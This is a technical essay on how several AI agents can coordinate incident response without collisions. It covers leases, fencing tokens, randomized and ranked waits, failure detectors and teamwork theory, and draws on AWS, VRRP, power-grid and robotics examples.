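Programs could no longer find the database. The deletion, which resulted from a collision between two of the three Enactors, also left the DNS system in an inconsistent state. None of the Enactors could then apply a new plan, so engineers had to repair the entry by hand. The failure began at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time. Engineers traced it to DNS by 12:38 a.m. and restored all the entries by 2:25 a.m.

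Amazon's plans already had an order, which could have served as a fencing token. But the Enactor compared the plans itself, and only at the start. If the DNS service had compared them at every write, it would have rejected the old plan. A rule against deleting any plan in use would also have kept the addresses in place. AWS switched off both programs worldwide and said it would fix the race and add protection against incorrect plans before turning them back on.

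The outage then exposed a weakness of leases. In EC2, the Amazon service that rents out computing power, a manager program holds a lease on each physical server and renews it by checking the server every few minutes. These checks depended on DynamoDB, so they failed during the outage, and the leases gradually ran out. Customers' existing machines kept running, but EC2 could not start new ones on servers without a lease. When DynamoDB came back, the manager tried to renew leases across the whole fleet. There were so many servers that the attempts timed out, and the retries added to the queue.

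AWS had no established procedure for this. At 4:14 a.m. its engineers began limiting incoming work and restarting some of the manager's machines, and by 5:28 a.m., three hours after the original fault ended, every server had a lease again. Problems with new machines and network connections continued into the afternoon. Four agents would not overload a database this way, but if every claim depends on one record, an outage of that record can make all the healthy responders lose their claims at once.

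### How coding agents claim work

Programmers already let AI agents claim tasks, mostly with simpler methods than Chubby's. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes the best-known example. Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had 16 agents write a compiler, a program that turns code into instructions a machine can run. An agent claimed a task by adding a small text file with the task's name to a folder shared through git, a system for tracking changes to code. If two agents claimed the same task, git forced the second to pick another. No dispatcher assigned tasks, and the agents had no other way to communicate.

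This worked well while the compiler was failing hundreds of separate tests, because each agent could work on a different one. But when the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel, they all ran into the same bug. Each agent fixed it and overwrote the others' changes, so 16 agents were no more useful than one. Carlini doesn't say why the lock files failed to prevent this. One possibility is that the agents named the files themselves, so two of them could have claimed the same bug under different names.

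Carlini solved the problem by dividing the work instead of improving the locks. A new test compiled most of Linux with GCC, an established compiler, and only a random selection of files with the agents' compiler, so each agent encountered bugs in different files. The shop has only one fault at 02:00, so dividing the work would not help. It needs one agent's claim to succeed and the other three agents to accept that theirs failed.

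Carlini mentions no time limit on his lock files, and one agent accidentally shut down its own process. If an agent did this while holding a lock, its task would stay locked until somebody removed the file, which is the problem leases are meant to correct.

Anthropic has built a similar method into Claude Code, its programming tool, as an experimental feature that is off by default. *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* describes a team of agents that shares a list on which each task is pending, in progress or completed. A lead agent can assign tasks, or the others can claim them, and file locking prevents two agents from claiming the same task at once. Anthropic warns that agents sometimes fail to mark a task as completed, which blocks any task that depends on it. Two agents editing the same file will also overwrite each other's work, so Anthropic advises giving each agent its own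 files. In an incident, a task wrongly left "in progress" could stop other agents from claiming a fault that no agent is repairing.

*Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Shared Context* (2026) describes a queue in which the first agent to claim a task gets it. No agent may hold more than one unfinished claim, so a fast agent cannot reserve everything. If an agent stops without finishing its task, any agent that needs the result produces it itself, reusing whatever the first agent shared. Agents therefore don't have to wait for a lease to expire, but two that need the same result could both start producing it.

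Preventing two agents from working on a task at the same time doesn't prevent them from doing it one after the other. In *Before the Pull Request*, Sarkar (2026) compared three arrangements using grite, a system he built for coordinating coding agents. In the first, agents chose tasks freely. In the second, they had to take a lease before starting a task. In the third, they took a lease and also checked a shared record of finished tasks. The table gives the results for 32 agents.

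| Arrangement | Completed work that repeated a finished task | Conflicting edits | Different tasks finished per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| No coordination | 78% | 410 | 2.33 |
| Leases only | 64% | 138 | 3.84 |
| Leases and a record of finished work | 0% | 48 | 8.00 |

Sarkar's agents were scripted programs working on abstract tasks, not language models, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often real agents would repeat each other's work. The scripts also obeyed every lease, whereas a language model might ignore one, since grite can't enforce them. But the reason for the difference applies to any kind of agent. Once an agent releases its lease, a record of current claims looks the same whether the task is finished or nobody has started it.

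This could happen at the shop at 02:05, after A has rolled back the faulty release and removed its name from the incident. D, which was busy when the alert arrived, would see an incident with no responder and repeat the rollback, which might bring the faulty release back. To prevent this, A should record the repair before it removes its name, or do both in one atomic step. The completed entry must also stay visible long enough for slow agents to see it. *The Agent Board* (2026), a shared task table for agents and people, keeps finished and failed tasks visible for a day.

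### Who keeps the record

One ordinary database may be enough for four agents. Jarmak considers a single durable database sufficient for a modest number of agents, provided that the record survives when agents fail. The database should also run somewhere other than the servers the agents repair, or the incident could take the record down too. Kleppmann advises asking what would happen if a claim failed. A simple store that occasionally loses a claim will do if two agents would only waste some effort, but the company needs stronger guarantees if they could corrupt data.

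If claims are stored in a single database, no agent can claim an incident while it is down. Chubby avoids this by keeping its record on five computers, and it works as long as at least three are running. The computers elect a *leader*, and only the leader reads and changes the record directly. A change counts once a majority, three of the five, have stored it. Any two majorities share at least one computer, so two leaders cannot both win a majority as long as that computer does not vote for both. After voting for a leader, a computer also will not elect another for a few seconds, and the leader keeps renewing this period.

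| Computers keeping the record | Majority | Failures the record survives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 |

If the leader fails, the others elect a new one. Burrows reports that two recent elections took four and six seconds, but that some took as long as 30. The timer on the claimants' leases stops until there is a new leader, so they can keep their claims through a short interruption. EC2's leases, by contrast, kept expiring while DynamoDB was down.

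A majority protects a claim only if the computers keep a record of it. Redlock also requires three of five computers to agree, but each one deletes a claim when its own clock shows that the time is up. In an example from Kleppmann, one client gets its claim from computers 1, 2 and 3. The clock on computer 3 then jumps forward, so its copy of the claim expires early, and another client gets a claim from computers 3, 4 and 5. Both clients now act as if they hold the lock. Sanfilippo replied that administrators can prevent such jumps, and agreed that Redlock should use clocks that only run forwards. Kleppmann prefers methods such as Paxos and Raft, in which a wrong clock can delay a decision but cannot lead to two conflicting ones.

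The same kind of record lets the shop's agents replace a failed dispatcher. Each agent tries to claim the role, and the one that succeeds puts its name in the record where the others can find it. The new dispatcher attaches its fencing token to every instruction. If the old dispatcher resumes and sends instructions, the agents can refuse them because their token is out of date. Since a separate service keeps the record, an agent can become dispatcher even if it is the only healthy one, whereas a vote among the four agents would require three of them to be running.

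### When the network splits

Suppose the company keeps its record on five computers and a fault cuts the network in two. Agents A and B can reach three of the computers, while C and D can reach the other two. All four can still send commands to the shop's servers. A and B can keep making claims because they can reach a majority of the computers. C and D can't make a claim or see whether anyone else has made one.

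Two situations look the same to C. In one, A has claimed the incident and is halfway through the repair. In the other, A and B have both crashed and nobody is responding. Any rule C follows will make it do the same thing in both. If it waits, it risks a missed response, and if it acts, it risks a collision. No rule can remove both risks unless C gets more information.

Some shared records keep working on both sides of a network split, but they allow more collisions. In *CodeCRDT*, Pugachev (2025) let up to five Claude agents claim pieces of a program through a shared document whose copies can accept changes separately and merge them later. An agent wrote its name beside a task, waited 50 milliseconds, then reread the entry and began work if its name was still there. When two agents claimed the same task, a fixed rule made every copy settle on the same winner once it had received both claims.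 Half of all updates took longer than 50 milliseconds to arrive and one in twenty took more than 200, so an agent could pass its check before a rival's claim reached it. If agents on opposite sides of a network split claimed the same task, both would pass.

The company can decide in advance which risk C should take. Suppose C estimates a probability p that somebody on the other side is responding. If it acts, the expected harm is p times the harm of a collision. If it waits, the expected harm is (1 − p) times the harm of a missed response. With the shop's figures of five minutes for a collision and 100 for a missed response, C should act unless p is above 100/105, or about 95%. If a collision could destroy the record of orders, that threshold would have to be much lower. Waiting is also less harmful if the split lasts only a minute, since C can check the record once the connection returns.

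An agent that loses contact with the record halfway through a repair also has to choose whether to pause or continue. Chubby warns a program when its lease may have lapsed, and the program can pause while it tries to re-establish contact. By default, it has 45 seconds to do so before its claims are treated as lost. An agent can easily pause between two checks, but pausing in the middle of a rollback could be harmful because it could leave half the servers on each version. The company should specify for each repair where the agent can safely stop.

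In some cases, the company can avoid the choice by storing the claim in the system under repair. Sanfilippo describes a version in which each claimant writes a random code into the resource it wants to change, then makes the change only if the code is still there. Any agent that can reach the resource can also reach the claim, so a network split elsewhere doesn't matter. But the faulty system must still be able to store and check a claim. Conflicting repairs can also go ahead if their claims are in separate systems. For example, A could store its claim in the traffic system and move customers to the standby site while B stored its claim in the server controller and restarted that site.

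## Taking turns by waiting and listening

Agents can also settle on one responder without a shared record, as long as they can send each other messages. When an alert arrives, each agent waits and listens. If it hears another agent claim the incident before its wait ends, it leaves the incident alone. Otherwise, it announces that it is taking the incident and starts the repair. This works only if the agents' waits differ, which a random draw or a ranking can ensure.

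### Random waits

Suppose each of N agents picks its wait at random, with every value between zero and W seconds equally likely, and an announcement takes d seconds to arrive. The agent with the shortest wait starts first. A second agent also starts if its wait ends within the next d seconds, before the announcement reaches it.

To find the chance of this, take any set of waits in which the shortest is more than d seconds shorter than all the others. Subtract d from every wait except the shortest. The result is a set of N waits between zero and W − d, and every such set comes from exactly one original. The safe sets therefore make up a share (1 − d/W)^N of all the possibilities, which gives

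chance that a second agent starts = 1 − (1 − d/W)^N.

The N waits also divide the W seconds into N + 1 stretches with the same average length. No agent acts during the first stretch, so the average time before a repair starts is W/(N + 1). The table shows the results for the shop's four agents, whose messages take one second.

| Longest possible wait (W) | Chance that a second agent starts | Average time before the first starts |
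|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 59% | 1 second |
| 20 seconds | 19% | 4 seconds |
| 60 seconds | 6.5% | 12 seconds |
| 5 minutes | 1.3% | 60 seconds |

Each of N agents waits a random time, chosen uniformly between 0 and W, and starts work unless it hears that another agent has started. That message takes time d to arrive. When W is much longer than d, the chance that a second agent also starts is roughly Nd/W, so tripling W cuts collisions to about a third but triples the average wait before the first agent starts. Multiplying the chance of a collision by that average wait gives slightly less than d, whatever the value of W, so only faster messages can reduce both.

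Given the shop's earlier figures for the harm from delays and collisions, the best W is about 133 seconds. The agents then wait 27 seconds on average and collide in 3% of incidents, and the expected harm equals 18 seconds of stoppage. Claiming the incident in a database takes a second or two and avoids nearly all of this harm, so random waiting makes most sense when the agents have no working record.

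Larger groups need a longer W, but this barely increases the time before the first agent responds. Ten agents with W = 50 seconds collide 18% of the time, and the first responds after 4.5 seconds on average. Both figures are about the same for four agents with W = 20 seconds.

A lost announcement causes a collision, because an agent that receives nothing starts when its wait ends. If each message has a 1% chance of getting lost, the first agent's announcement fails to reach at least one of the other three agents in 3% of incidents. With W = 60, this raises the chance of a collision from 6.5% to 9.3%, and a longer W doesn't reduce the extra risk. Sending every announcement twice removes nearly all of that risk if losses are independent. If the network splits, each side picks its own responder.

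A missed response is still possible if the first agent announces the repair and then crashes. *A Reliable Multicast Framework for Light-weight Sessions and Application Level Framing* (Floyd, Jacobson and colleagues, 1997) describes how Scalable Reliable Multicast (SRM), a method for sending the same data to many computers, handles a similar problem. When a packet of data goes missing, hundreds of computers may notice at once, and the network would clog if they all asked for a new copy. Each one therefore waits for a random time before sending its request to the whole group. If a computer receives another's request while it is waiting, it holds back its own and draws a new random wait from a range twice as long. If the data still hasn't come when that wait ends, it sends its request.

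SRM can tolerate far more duplication than the shop can. In one example from Floyd and colleagues, a group of 100 computers, all equally far apart, would send about ten requests for each lost packet. That is a good result compared with 99, since an extra request only wastes some capacity, whereas an extra restart can take the shop down.

### Letting the best-placed agent wait least

In SRM, a computer also waits longer before requesting a missing packet if data takes longer to reach it from the sender. If the computers are in a chain and the waits contain no random part, exactly one of them sends a request. The computer just past the point where the packet was lost detects the loss first and has the shortest wait, so its request reaches each of the others before their waits end.

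The first program to use the method, a shared whiteboard called wb, combined ranking with chance. When someone asked for a missing drawing, the computer that had created it waited a random time between 100 and 200 milliseconds before resending it, while the others that had a copy waited between 200 and 400. The creator therefore usually answered, and if it had left the session, one of the others answered at random.

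The shop could give its agents fixed waits in order of rank. Suppose an alert may reach one agent up to two seconds later than another, and an announcement takes one second. Waits that increase by five seconds from one agent to the next then leave a safe margin. The hash scores from the earlier example rank the agents B, D, A, C for incident 4172, so B starts immediately, D waits five seconds, A ten and C fifteen. If B is healthy, a second agent starts only if B's announcement is lost or unusually slow.

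Graded waits also correct a weakness of the hash calculation, which left the incident without a responder when B had crashed and D did not know. Now D starts after five seconds of silence, even if it doesn't know about the crash. The agents still need the same list of names, but that list changes much less often than the list of running agents.

Each agent's wait can also depend on how quickly it expects to fix the problem. In the auction described earlier, B could restore payments in five minutes, C in seven and A in nine. If each agent waited two seconds for every minute it expected to need, B would start after 10 seconds, before C at 14 and A at 18. The fastest agent would respond, as in the auction, but without a manager. Copies that make the same estimate would still tie, so each agent should add a few seconds according to its rank.

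Computer networks have long used graded waits to replace failed routers, the machines that pass traffic between networks. Under the Virtual Router Redundancy Protocol (VRRP), one router is active and the others are backups. The 2024 version of the standard, published by the IETF, a body that sets technical standards for the internet, gives the timing rules. The active router normally announces itself once a second. Each backup has a priority from 1 to 254 and takes over when it has received no announcement for

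3 × interval + (256 − priority)/256 × interval.

With a one-second interval, a backup with priority 200 waits 3.22 seconds and one with priority 100 waits 3.61. The first has 0.39 seconds to announce itself before the second takes over too. If the priorities were 101 and 100, it would have only 0.004 seconds, which may be too short for a message to arrive. The standard advises administrators to set priorities far apart. A router that is shutting down can also announce a priority of zero, and the backups then skip the three intervals and wait only for the last part of the formula. The backup with priority 200 takes over in 0.22 seconds.

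The IETF warns that several active routers can be as disruptive as none. If two routers become active, the one with the lower priority stops being active when it receives the other's announcement. If their priorities are equal, the one with the lower network address stops instead. The shop's agents could use the same rule, but it would not undo a restart that had already begun.

### When a backup misreads the silence

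Power grids use staggered waits that need no messages. A protective relay measures the voltage and current on a power line and disconnects the line when it detects a fault, such as a short circuit. Some relays also cover the lines beyond their own. When such a relay detects a distant fault, it waits one or two seconds so that the relay nearest the fault can act first. If the nearer relay cuts off the fault, the waiting relay's measurements return to normal and it does nothing.

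The shop's agents could watch the payments in the same way, but a repair takes five minutes to show any effect, so each agent would have to wait more than five minutes longer than the one before it. If the agents use announcements instead, their waits only need to differ by a few seconds.

On 14 August 2003, backup relays helped spread a blackout across the north-eastern United States and Ontario. Such a relay detects faults by dividing a line's voltage by its current, and a low result normally indicates a short circuit. Several lines in northern Ohio had failed that afternoon, leaving the remaining ones with heavy currents and low voltages. At 16:05:57, a backup relay on the important Sammis–Star line misidentified these conditions as a distant fault and disconnected the line. The current moved to other lines, where it produced the same misleading measurements. In under five minutes, backup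 relays disconnected thirteen other important lines. Some of these relays, in Michigan, had no deliberate delay.

Every relay worked according to its settings. Investigators concluded that the relays greatly widened and sped up the blackout, though they did not cause it. Without them, the overloaded lines might have stayed in service for another 20 or 30 minutes, perhaps long enough for operators to cut demand.

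Waiting could not have prevented this mistake, because the overload lasted longer than the delay and there was no fault for a nearer relay to clear. The backup relays could not distinguish a nearer relay that had failed from one that had no reason to act.

Agents at the shop could make the same mistake. Suppose the card company is causing the failed payments. B, D and A each find nothing to repair and stay silent. C, the last in line, concludes that the servers are at fault, takes the silence to mean that the others have crashed, and restarts healthy machines. To prevent this, an agent that decides against a repair should announce its decision and its reasons.

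### Urgency that grows with neglect

Insect colonies divide their work without a ranking or a dispatcher. Bonabeau, Theraulaz and Deneubourg (1998) explain this with a model in which each insect has a *response threshold* for each task, and the insects with the lowest thresholds act first. Lecture slides from the University of Oslo (2021) give the example of feeding larvae. If the ants that usually feed them disappear, the larvae's demand grows until it reaches the thresholds of other ants, and feeding brings it down again. The model also accounts for what the biologist E. O. Wilson observed in 1984. When he reduced the share of small workers in ant colonies, the large ones took over tasks they normally left alone.

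In a common form of the model, an individual with threshold θ (theta) that meets a task of urgency s takes it up with probability

s^n / (s^n + θ^n).

The probability is one half when s equals θ, and a larger n makes the change around that point sharper.

Suppose the urgency of the shop's incident rises by 1 every ten seconds, and two agents decide at each step whether to act. A is free and has a threshold of 2. B is busy with other work and has a threshold of 10. With n = 2, their chances of acting are as follows.

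| Time without a responder | Urgency | A acts | B acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 1 | 20% | 1% |
| 20 seconds | 2 | 50% | 4% |
| 30 seconds | 3 | 69% | 8% |
| 50 seconds | 5 | 86% | 20% |
| 100 seconds | 10 | 96% | 50% |

If the first agent to act stops the other from responding, A responds alone in 91% of incidents and B alone in 4%. In the remaining 5%, they act in the same step and collide. A repair starts after 23 seconds on average. If A has crashed, B takes over after 63 seconds on average, without needing to know that A is down.

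Differences between the thresholds prevent most of the collisions. If both agents had a threshold of 2, they would act in the same step in 29% of incidents. The company can give each copy its own threshold, or let the copies develop different ones. In *Response threshold reinforcement and division of labour in insect societies*, Theraulaz, Bonabeau and Deneubourg describe a version of the model in which doing a task lowers an individual's threshold for it and neglecting it raises the threshold, so individuals that start out identical become specialists.

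Urgency is easy to measure for larvae because feeding them directly reduces their demand, whereas the shop's payments keep failing until a repair is complete. If urgency depended only on failed payments, it would keep rising while A worked, and B would almost certainly join in before A had finished. So the agents should reset the urgency when a colleague announces a repair, and can let it rise again if the colleague stalls, as the next section explains.

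### Can language models draw lots?

All these methods rely on an agent being able to choose how long to wait, wait that long, and notice announcements in the meantime, and language models are bad at all three.

Copies of a model often pick the same "random" number. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, for a random whole number from 1 to 10 in 200 separate calls, and it answered 7 in 97% of them. If the shop's four agents chose their waits this way, all four would pick seven seconds in 89% of incidents. With fair draws, that would happen in one incident in 10,000. For numbers from 1 to 100, 78% of the answers were 42. When the researchers ruled out 42, the model answered 37 about half the time.

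Newer models have the same weakness. *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (Zhao, Du and Wang, 2026) asked 11 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, to draw numbers from 15 probability distributions. When each number came from a separate call, as it would with separate agents, ten of the models failed on every distribution. In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) told Gemini models to inspect one of four servers, A to D, choosing each equally often. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose C 70% of the time, B 30%, and the other two almost never. If the letters stood for turns in a queue, two copies would pick the same turn 58% of the time, compared with 25% for fair draws.

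The cause seems to be the later stages of training, which teach a model to follow instructions. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) compares 15 models before and after this training, and all 15 chose numbers less evenly after it. Jang and colleagues found the same in three families of models. Raising the temperature setting does not solve the problem. On some tasks the model gave one answer so often that producing the right mix would have needed a temperature of about 17, and the maximum was 2. Asking the model to reason step by step also helped little.

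*Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) found that most of the models it tested chose almost evenly among four-digit PINs. A designer could turn such a PIN into a waiting time. But the same models chose very unevenly from smaller ranges, and their coin tosses depended on the language of the request, so this would be an unreliable way to give agents different waiting times.

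Letting the model run a program that draws the number is better, but it can fail in a less obvious way. Gu and colleagues let Gemini models run code, and the models correctly called a random number generator. The generator apparently started every run from the same *seed*, the number that determines its whole sequence, so it kept producing the same result. Telling the models to use the current time as the seed helped, although Gemini 2.5 did not always do it. Some bias could still appear when several draws happened almost simultaneously, as they would when four agents receive one alert.

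Models also keep time badly. The models tested in *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (Garikaparthi, 2026) overestimated how long their own tasks would take by a factor of four to seven, and the agents in *AgentTime* also overestimated. *ChronoState* (2026) cites research on agents that ignore the real time passing between their turns, and so rely on old information or repeat commands unnecessarily. An agent told to wait 20 seconds can't reliably tell when the time is up without a signal from outside the model.

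*Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* (2025) points out that a model cannot take in new information while it is producing text, so it cannot listen while it is thinking. If each agent thinks for ten seconds after its wait ends and only then announces itself, its colleagues learn of its decision after 11 seconds instead of one. With W = 60, this raises the chance of a collision from 6.5% to 56%. Thinking times that vary between incidents would also disrupt graded waits, because a high-ranked agent that thinks for a long time could announce itself after a lower-ranked one.

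The ordinary program that runs around each model can avoid all these problems if it handles the waiting itself:

1. When the alert arrives, the program draws a wait from the operating system's random number generator, or looks up the agent's rank.
2. It starts a timer and listens for announcements. Meanwhile, the model can study the incident, but the program blocks any command that would change the shop.
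3. If a colleague's announcement arrives, the program tells the model to stand down.
4. If the timer runs out first, the program sends the agent's own announcement immediately, then sends it again in case the first is lost.
5. Only then does it let the model start a repair. If the model decides that no repair is needed, the program announces that too.

The model's thinking time then no longer affects who goes first, and d in the formula is again the one-second message delay. The wait also wastes less time, because the winning agent has already begun its diagnosis. If the company starts all four agents from one saved copy of a machine, it should check that their random number generators do not share a seed.

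## Announcing progress and replacing a failed responder

If A claims the payment fault and then gets stuck, B, C and D leave the fault alone. A lease does not help if A's software keeps renewing it while the model makes no progress. The other agents therefore need progress updates from the responder during the repair, and a rule for what to do when the updates stop.

### What a responder owes the others

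The theory of *joint intentions* explains why members of a team must keep each other informed. *On Acting Together* (Levesque, Cohen and Nunes, 1990) begins with two drivers who agree to travel in convoy until the one behind knows his way home. Suppose each simply intends to do his part as long as the other does. If the leader realises that he doesn't know the way after all, he can no longer intend to lead, and nothing in the agreement stops him from speeding off. The follower can pull over without a signal once he recognises the road. Each driver may also wrongly suspect the other of having quit. If the follower stops with engine trouble, for example, the leader may assume that the follower now knows the way and drive on.

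The researchers replace this arrangement with a *joint commitment*. Two or more agents are jointly committed to a goal when:

- they mutually believe that nobody has achieved it yet, meaning that each believes it, believes that the others believe it, and so on;
- they mutually believe that each of them wants it achieved;
- until they mutually believe that the goal is achieved, impossible or no longer relevant, each one either pursues it or, having privately learned that it is achieved or impossible, tries to make this known to the rest.

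An agent that learns the goal is out of reach can stop working on it, but must then tell the team. It must not drop the goal just because it suspects that a colleague has dropped it. The shop's agents did something similar on the first night, when each stopped pursuing the repair because of a guess about the others. Cohen and Levesque (1991), in *Teamwork*, argue that agents accept the effort of communicating because it lets them share work in a way that survives certain failures and misunderstandings.

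For the shop, the duties might look like this:

| Announcement | When | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the incident | Before any change | Agent's name and the incident's number |
| Plan | Before the first command | The repair, the systems it will change, and when results should appear |
| Progress | At each expected result, or when one is late | Evidence from the system and a new finishing time |
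| Completion | After checking the payments | What the agent changed and what it measured |
| Giving up | As soon as it stops trying | What it changed, what it ruled out, and the state it is leaving behind |

The theory directly requires the last two. Announcing the plan helps prevent collisions if the agent then pauses. On the second night, A and B acted before their announcements could arrive. If both had waited two seconds after announcing, each would have known of the conflict before sending a command, and a rule such as alphabetical order could have decided which agent went ahead.

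The announcement that an agent is giving up is the easiest one to miss, because an agent that crashes or runs out of time can't send it. The program around the model should therefore send it whenever the model stops, for any reason.

### Helicopters that waited forever

The computer scientist Milind Tambe turned the theory into working software after a team of simulated military helicopters kept failing. Each pilot was a separate program, with hand-written plans for what to tell the others and when. This worked with two or three pilots, but larger teams broke down in exercises in 1995 and 1996. Tambe, in *Towards Flexible Teamwork*, lists nine failures, including these:

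- A commander broke off an attack and flew home alone, leaving its company at the battle position.
- A scout flew ahead and crashed into a hillside, and the rest of the company waited indefinitely for its report.
- The orders assigned nobody to scout, and the company again waited indefinitely.
- A pilot destroyed an enemy vehicle without telling anybody, so the team planned an unnecessary detour around it.

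All four could happen at the shop. An agent could give up without announcing it, crash while holding a claim, rely on an ownership table with an empty row, or finish a repair that another agent then repeats.

Tambe first added a special rule for each failure, but new failures kept appearing. He then wrote STEAM, a set of about 300 general rules for teamwork. Under STEAM, a pilot can end a shared activity only by updating what the team believes about it, so the commander can't leave without telling its company. The designer also specifies whether an activity needs every role or any one of several, and whether one role depends on another. If waiting at the holding point needs both a scout and a main group, each pilot that learns of the scout's crash can infer that waiting is now pointless.

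The team then looks for a replacement:

1. Each pilot works out who has the ability to fill the role.
2. It rules out anyone whose present role the team can't spare.
3. A suitable substitute announces that it is taking over.
4. The substitute drops any old duties that conflict with the new one.

If A crashed during a rollback at the shop while B was repairing a database, the second step would rule out B. Tambe reports that STEAM addressed all nine failures, although in two of them no replacement was possible and the company could only go home instead of waiting.

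STEAM also limits how much the pilots talk. A pilot sends a message if

(chance that the others don't already know) × (harm if they don't) > cost of the message.

Suppose an extra message does as much harm as one second of stoppage. A has just repaired the payments, and there is a 20% chance that D won't notice and will repeat the rollback, which would stop the shop for five minutes. The expected harm of silence is 60 seconds of stoppage, so A should announce the repair. If the news is only that the third of ten servers has restarted, and the other agents can see this on a shared display, silence is better. When the news is uncertain, an agent using STEAM can send a milder message to warn the team of a threat to the plan without telling them to abandon it. An agent whose repair is going badly could use it to put a backup on alert.

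Tambe compared this rule with two simpler ones, always communicating and rarely communicating, in teams of four pilots. Pilots that followed the original rule and pilots that always communicated completed their mission under all six conditions tested, but those that always communicated sent at least ten times as many messages. Pilots that rarely communicated got stuck on the way to the battle position, even under normal conditions. With more than six pilots, the team that always communicated was too slow to run in real time on the available computer.

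In STEAM, a rule triggered each of the pilots' messages, so no report could be missed. A language model might omit a report. As with timed waits, the program around the model can send the routine announcements and keep an incident open until the model has supplied the rest.

### Why no message settles everything

Levesque and colleagues assume that the members of a team can always reach mutual belief, and Tambe leaves unreliable channels for future work. The *two generals problem*, which computer scientist Jim Gray introduced in 1978, illustrates the difficulty they leave out. Two generals on separate hills will win if they attack together, but either will lose if he attacks alone. They can communicate only by a messenger, whom the enemy may capture. The first general sends "attack at dawn", but he won't attack until he knows the message arrived. The second sends a confirmation, but he needs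 to know the confirmation arrived, and so on.

*Knowledge and common knowledge in a distributed environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) proves that no number of messages is enough for the generals to coordinate an attack. If no messages are delivered, the second general doesn't know the plan, so the two can't coordinate. Now suppose that k messages are not enough but k + 1 are. Whoever sends the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived. Since the generals always attack together, the other must attack even if that message is lost. So k messages would have been enough, which contradicts the assumption. According to *Common knowledge revisited*, under any correct method, neither general ever attacks.

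A handover at the shop has the same structure. A should stop only if B starts, and B should start only if A stops. Over an unreliable network, no protocol that ever lets them switch can guarantee that either both switch or neither does.

The agents can, however, choose how the handover fails if a message is lost. If A stops before telling B to start, a lost message leaves the incident without a responder but can't cause a collision. If B starts before telling A to stop, a lost message leaves two responders. Sending the message several times makes either failure rare, though a network split would block every copy.

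Levesque and colleagues suggest in a footnote that the members can instead agree in advance on an expiry date, after which the commitment ends whatever has happened to the goal. The commitment then works like a lease, and no member has to send a final message to end it.

### Dead or only slow

When a responder stops sending messages, the other agents can't tell whether it has crashed or is just slow. *Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems* (Chandra and Toueg, 1996) describes failure detectors, which are programs that keep a list of the computers they suspect have crashed, and gives two properties for judging them. *Completeness* means that the detector eventually suspects every crashed computer. *Accuracy* limits how often it suspects a working one. Either property is easy to achieve alone, because a detector can be complete by suspecting every computer or perfectly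 accurate by suspecting none.

Most detectors use a *heartbeat*, a regular signal that an agent is still running, and suspect that an agent has failed after a set time without one. Suppose the shop's agents each send a heartbeat every ten seconds, and each heartbeat has an independent 2% chance of being lost. A healthy repair lasts five minutes, or 30 heartbeats. As before, 1% of responders crash, a false takeover causes a collision that stops the shop for five minutes, and three seconds without a responder count as one second of stoppage.

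| Missed heartbeats before takeover | False takeovers in healthy repairs | Delay after a crash | Average harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | Up to 10 seconds | 135 seconds |
| 2 | 1.1% | 10 to 20 seconds | 3.4 seconds |
| 3 | 0.02% | 20 to 30 seconds | 0.15 seconds |

A limit of three missed heartbeats looks safe only because the example treats lost heartbeats as independent. If one healthy repair in 200 includes a minute-long freeze that causes six missed heartbeats in a row, the average harm with a limit of three rises to about 1.6 seconds. A limit of seven would reduce it to about 0.3 seconds.

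The company won't know these rates at the start. Chandra and Toueg describe a detector that adjusts its timeouts as it runs. When it receives a heartbeat from a computer it had suspected of failing, it removes the computer from its list of suspects and allows it a longer silence in future. The shop's agents send heartbeats all day, so most of these mistakes can happen when there is no incident and a false suspicion does no harm.

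Some mistakes will remain, so they should do as little damage as possible. In the agreement methods that Chandra and Toueg study, a failure detector that is always wrong can stop the computers from deciding but can never make them decide on different things. The shop can aim for something similar by having a new responder make a new claim, with a fencing token, before it changes anything. Isis, an older system, forced any suspected computer to crash, which made the suspicion true. At the shop, this could stop a rollback halfway through.

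Heartbeats don't show whether the repair is advancing, because the program around A can send them on time while the model keeps rereading the same log file. The system under repair provides better evidence. During a rollback, for example, the deployment system can count how many servers have returned to the old version. If A planned for three of ten to be back by 02:03 and the count is still zero, B has a reason to step in even though A's heartbeats are on time. If the count is rising slowly, that is a reason to extend A's deadline.

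### Robots that lose patience

The roboticist Lynne Parker's ALLIANCE system, from Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the 1990s, has a single rule for replacing a team member that covers both silence and slowness. The system has no dispatcher. Parker writes in *ALLIANCE* that each robot chooses its own task based on the needs of the mission, the activities of the other robots, the surroundings and its own internal state, which includes two "motivations", impatience and acquiescence.

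For each task, a robot keeps a number that measures how motivated it is to start. At every step, the number changes as follows:

new motivation = (old motivation + impatience) × needed × free × no new starter × not giving up

Each of the last four terms is either 1 or 0, so any of them can reset the motivation to zero. This happens when the robot's sensors show that the task isn't needed, the robot is busy with a different task, another robot has just started this one, or the robot itself gives up on it. Once the motivation passes a threshold, the robot begins the task and announces it at regular intervals.

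A robot's impatience grows quickly when nobody is doing the task and slowly when a colleague announces that it is doing it. The colleague's announcements slow this growth only for a limited time. A colleague can also reset the waiting robot's motivation to zero only the first time that colleague starts the task, so a robot that repeatedly starts and fails can't prevent the others from taking over indefinitely.

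Suppose B's threshold at the shop is 60, and its impatience adds 6 a second to its motivation if nobody is handling the incident and 0.1 a second if a colleague is. A starts a repair, which sets B's motivation to zero.

- If A keeps announcing but never finishes, and its announcements count for seven minutes, B reaches 42 by the end of that time. Its impatience then speeds up, and it takes over three seconds later.
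- If A goes silent after a minute, and B treats 15 seconds of silence as a failure, B takes over about 24 seconds after A's last message.

So B waits for a slow agent but acts quickly when one disappears. B, C and D need different rates, or all three will stop waiting at the same time.

*Acquiescence* is the opposite tendency. A robot gives up a task if it has worked on it for a certain time and another robot has taken over, or if it has worked on it for a longer time without success, even if no other robot is available. It can then try something more useful. In the incident example, A would leave the incident to B after being replaced, instead of trying to take it back.

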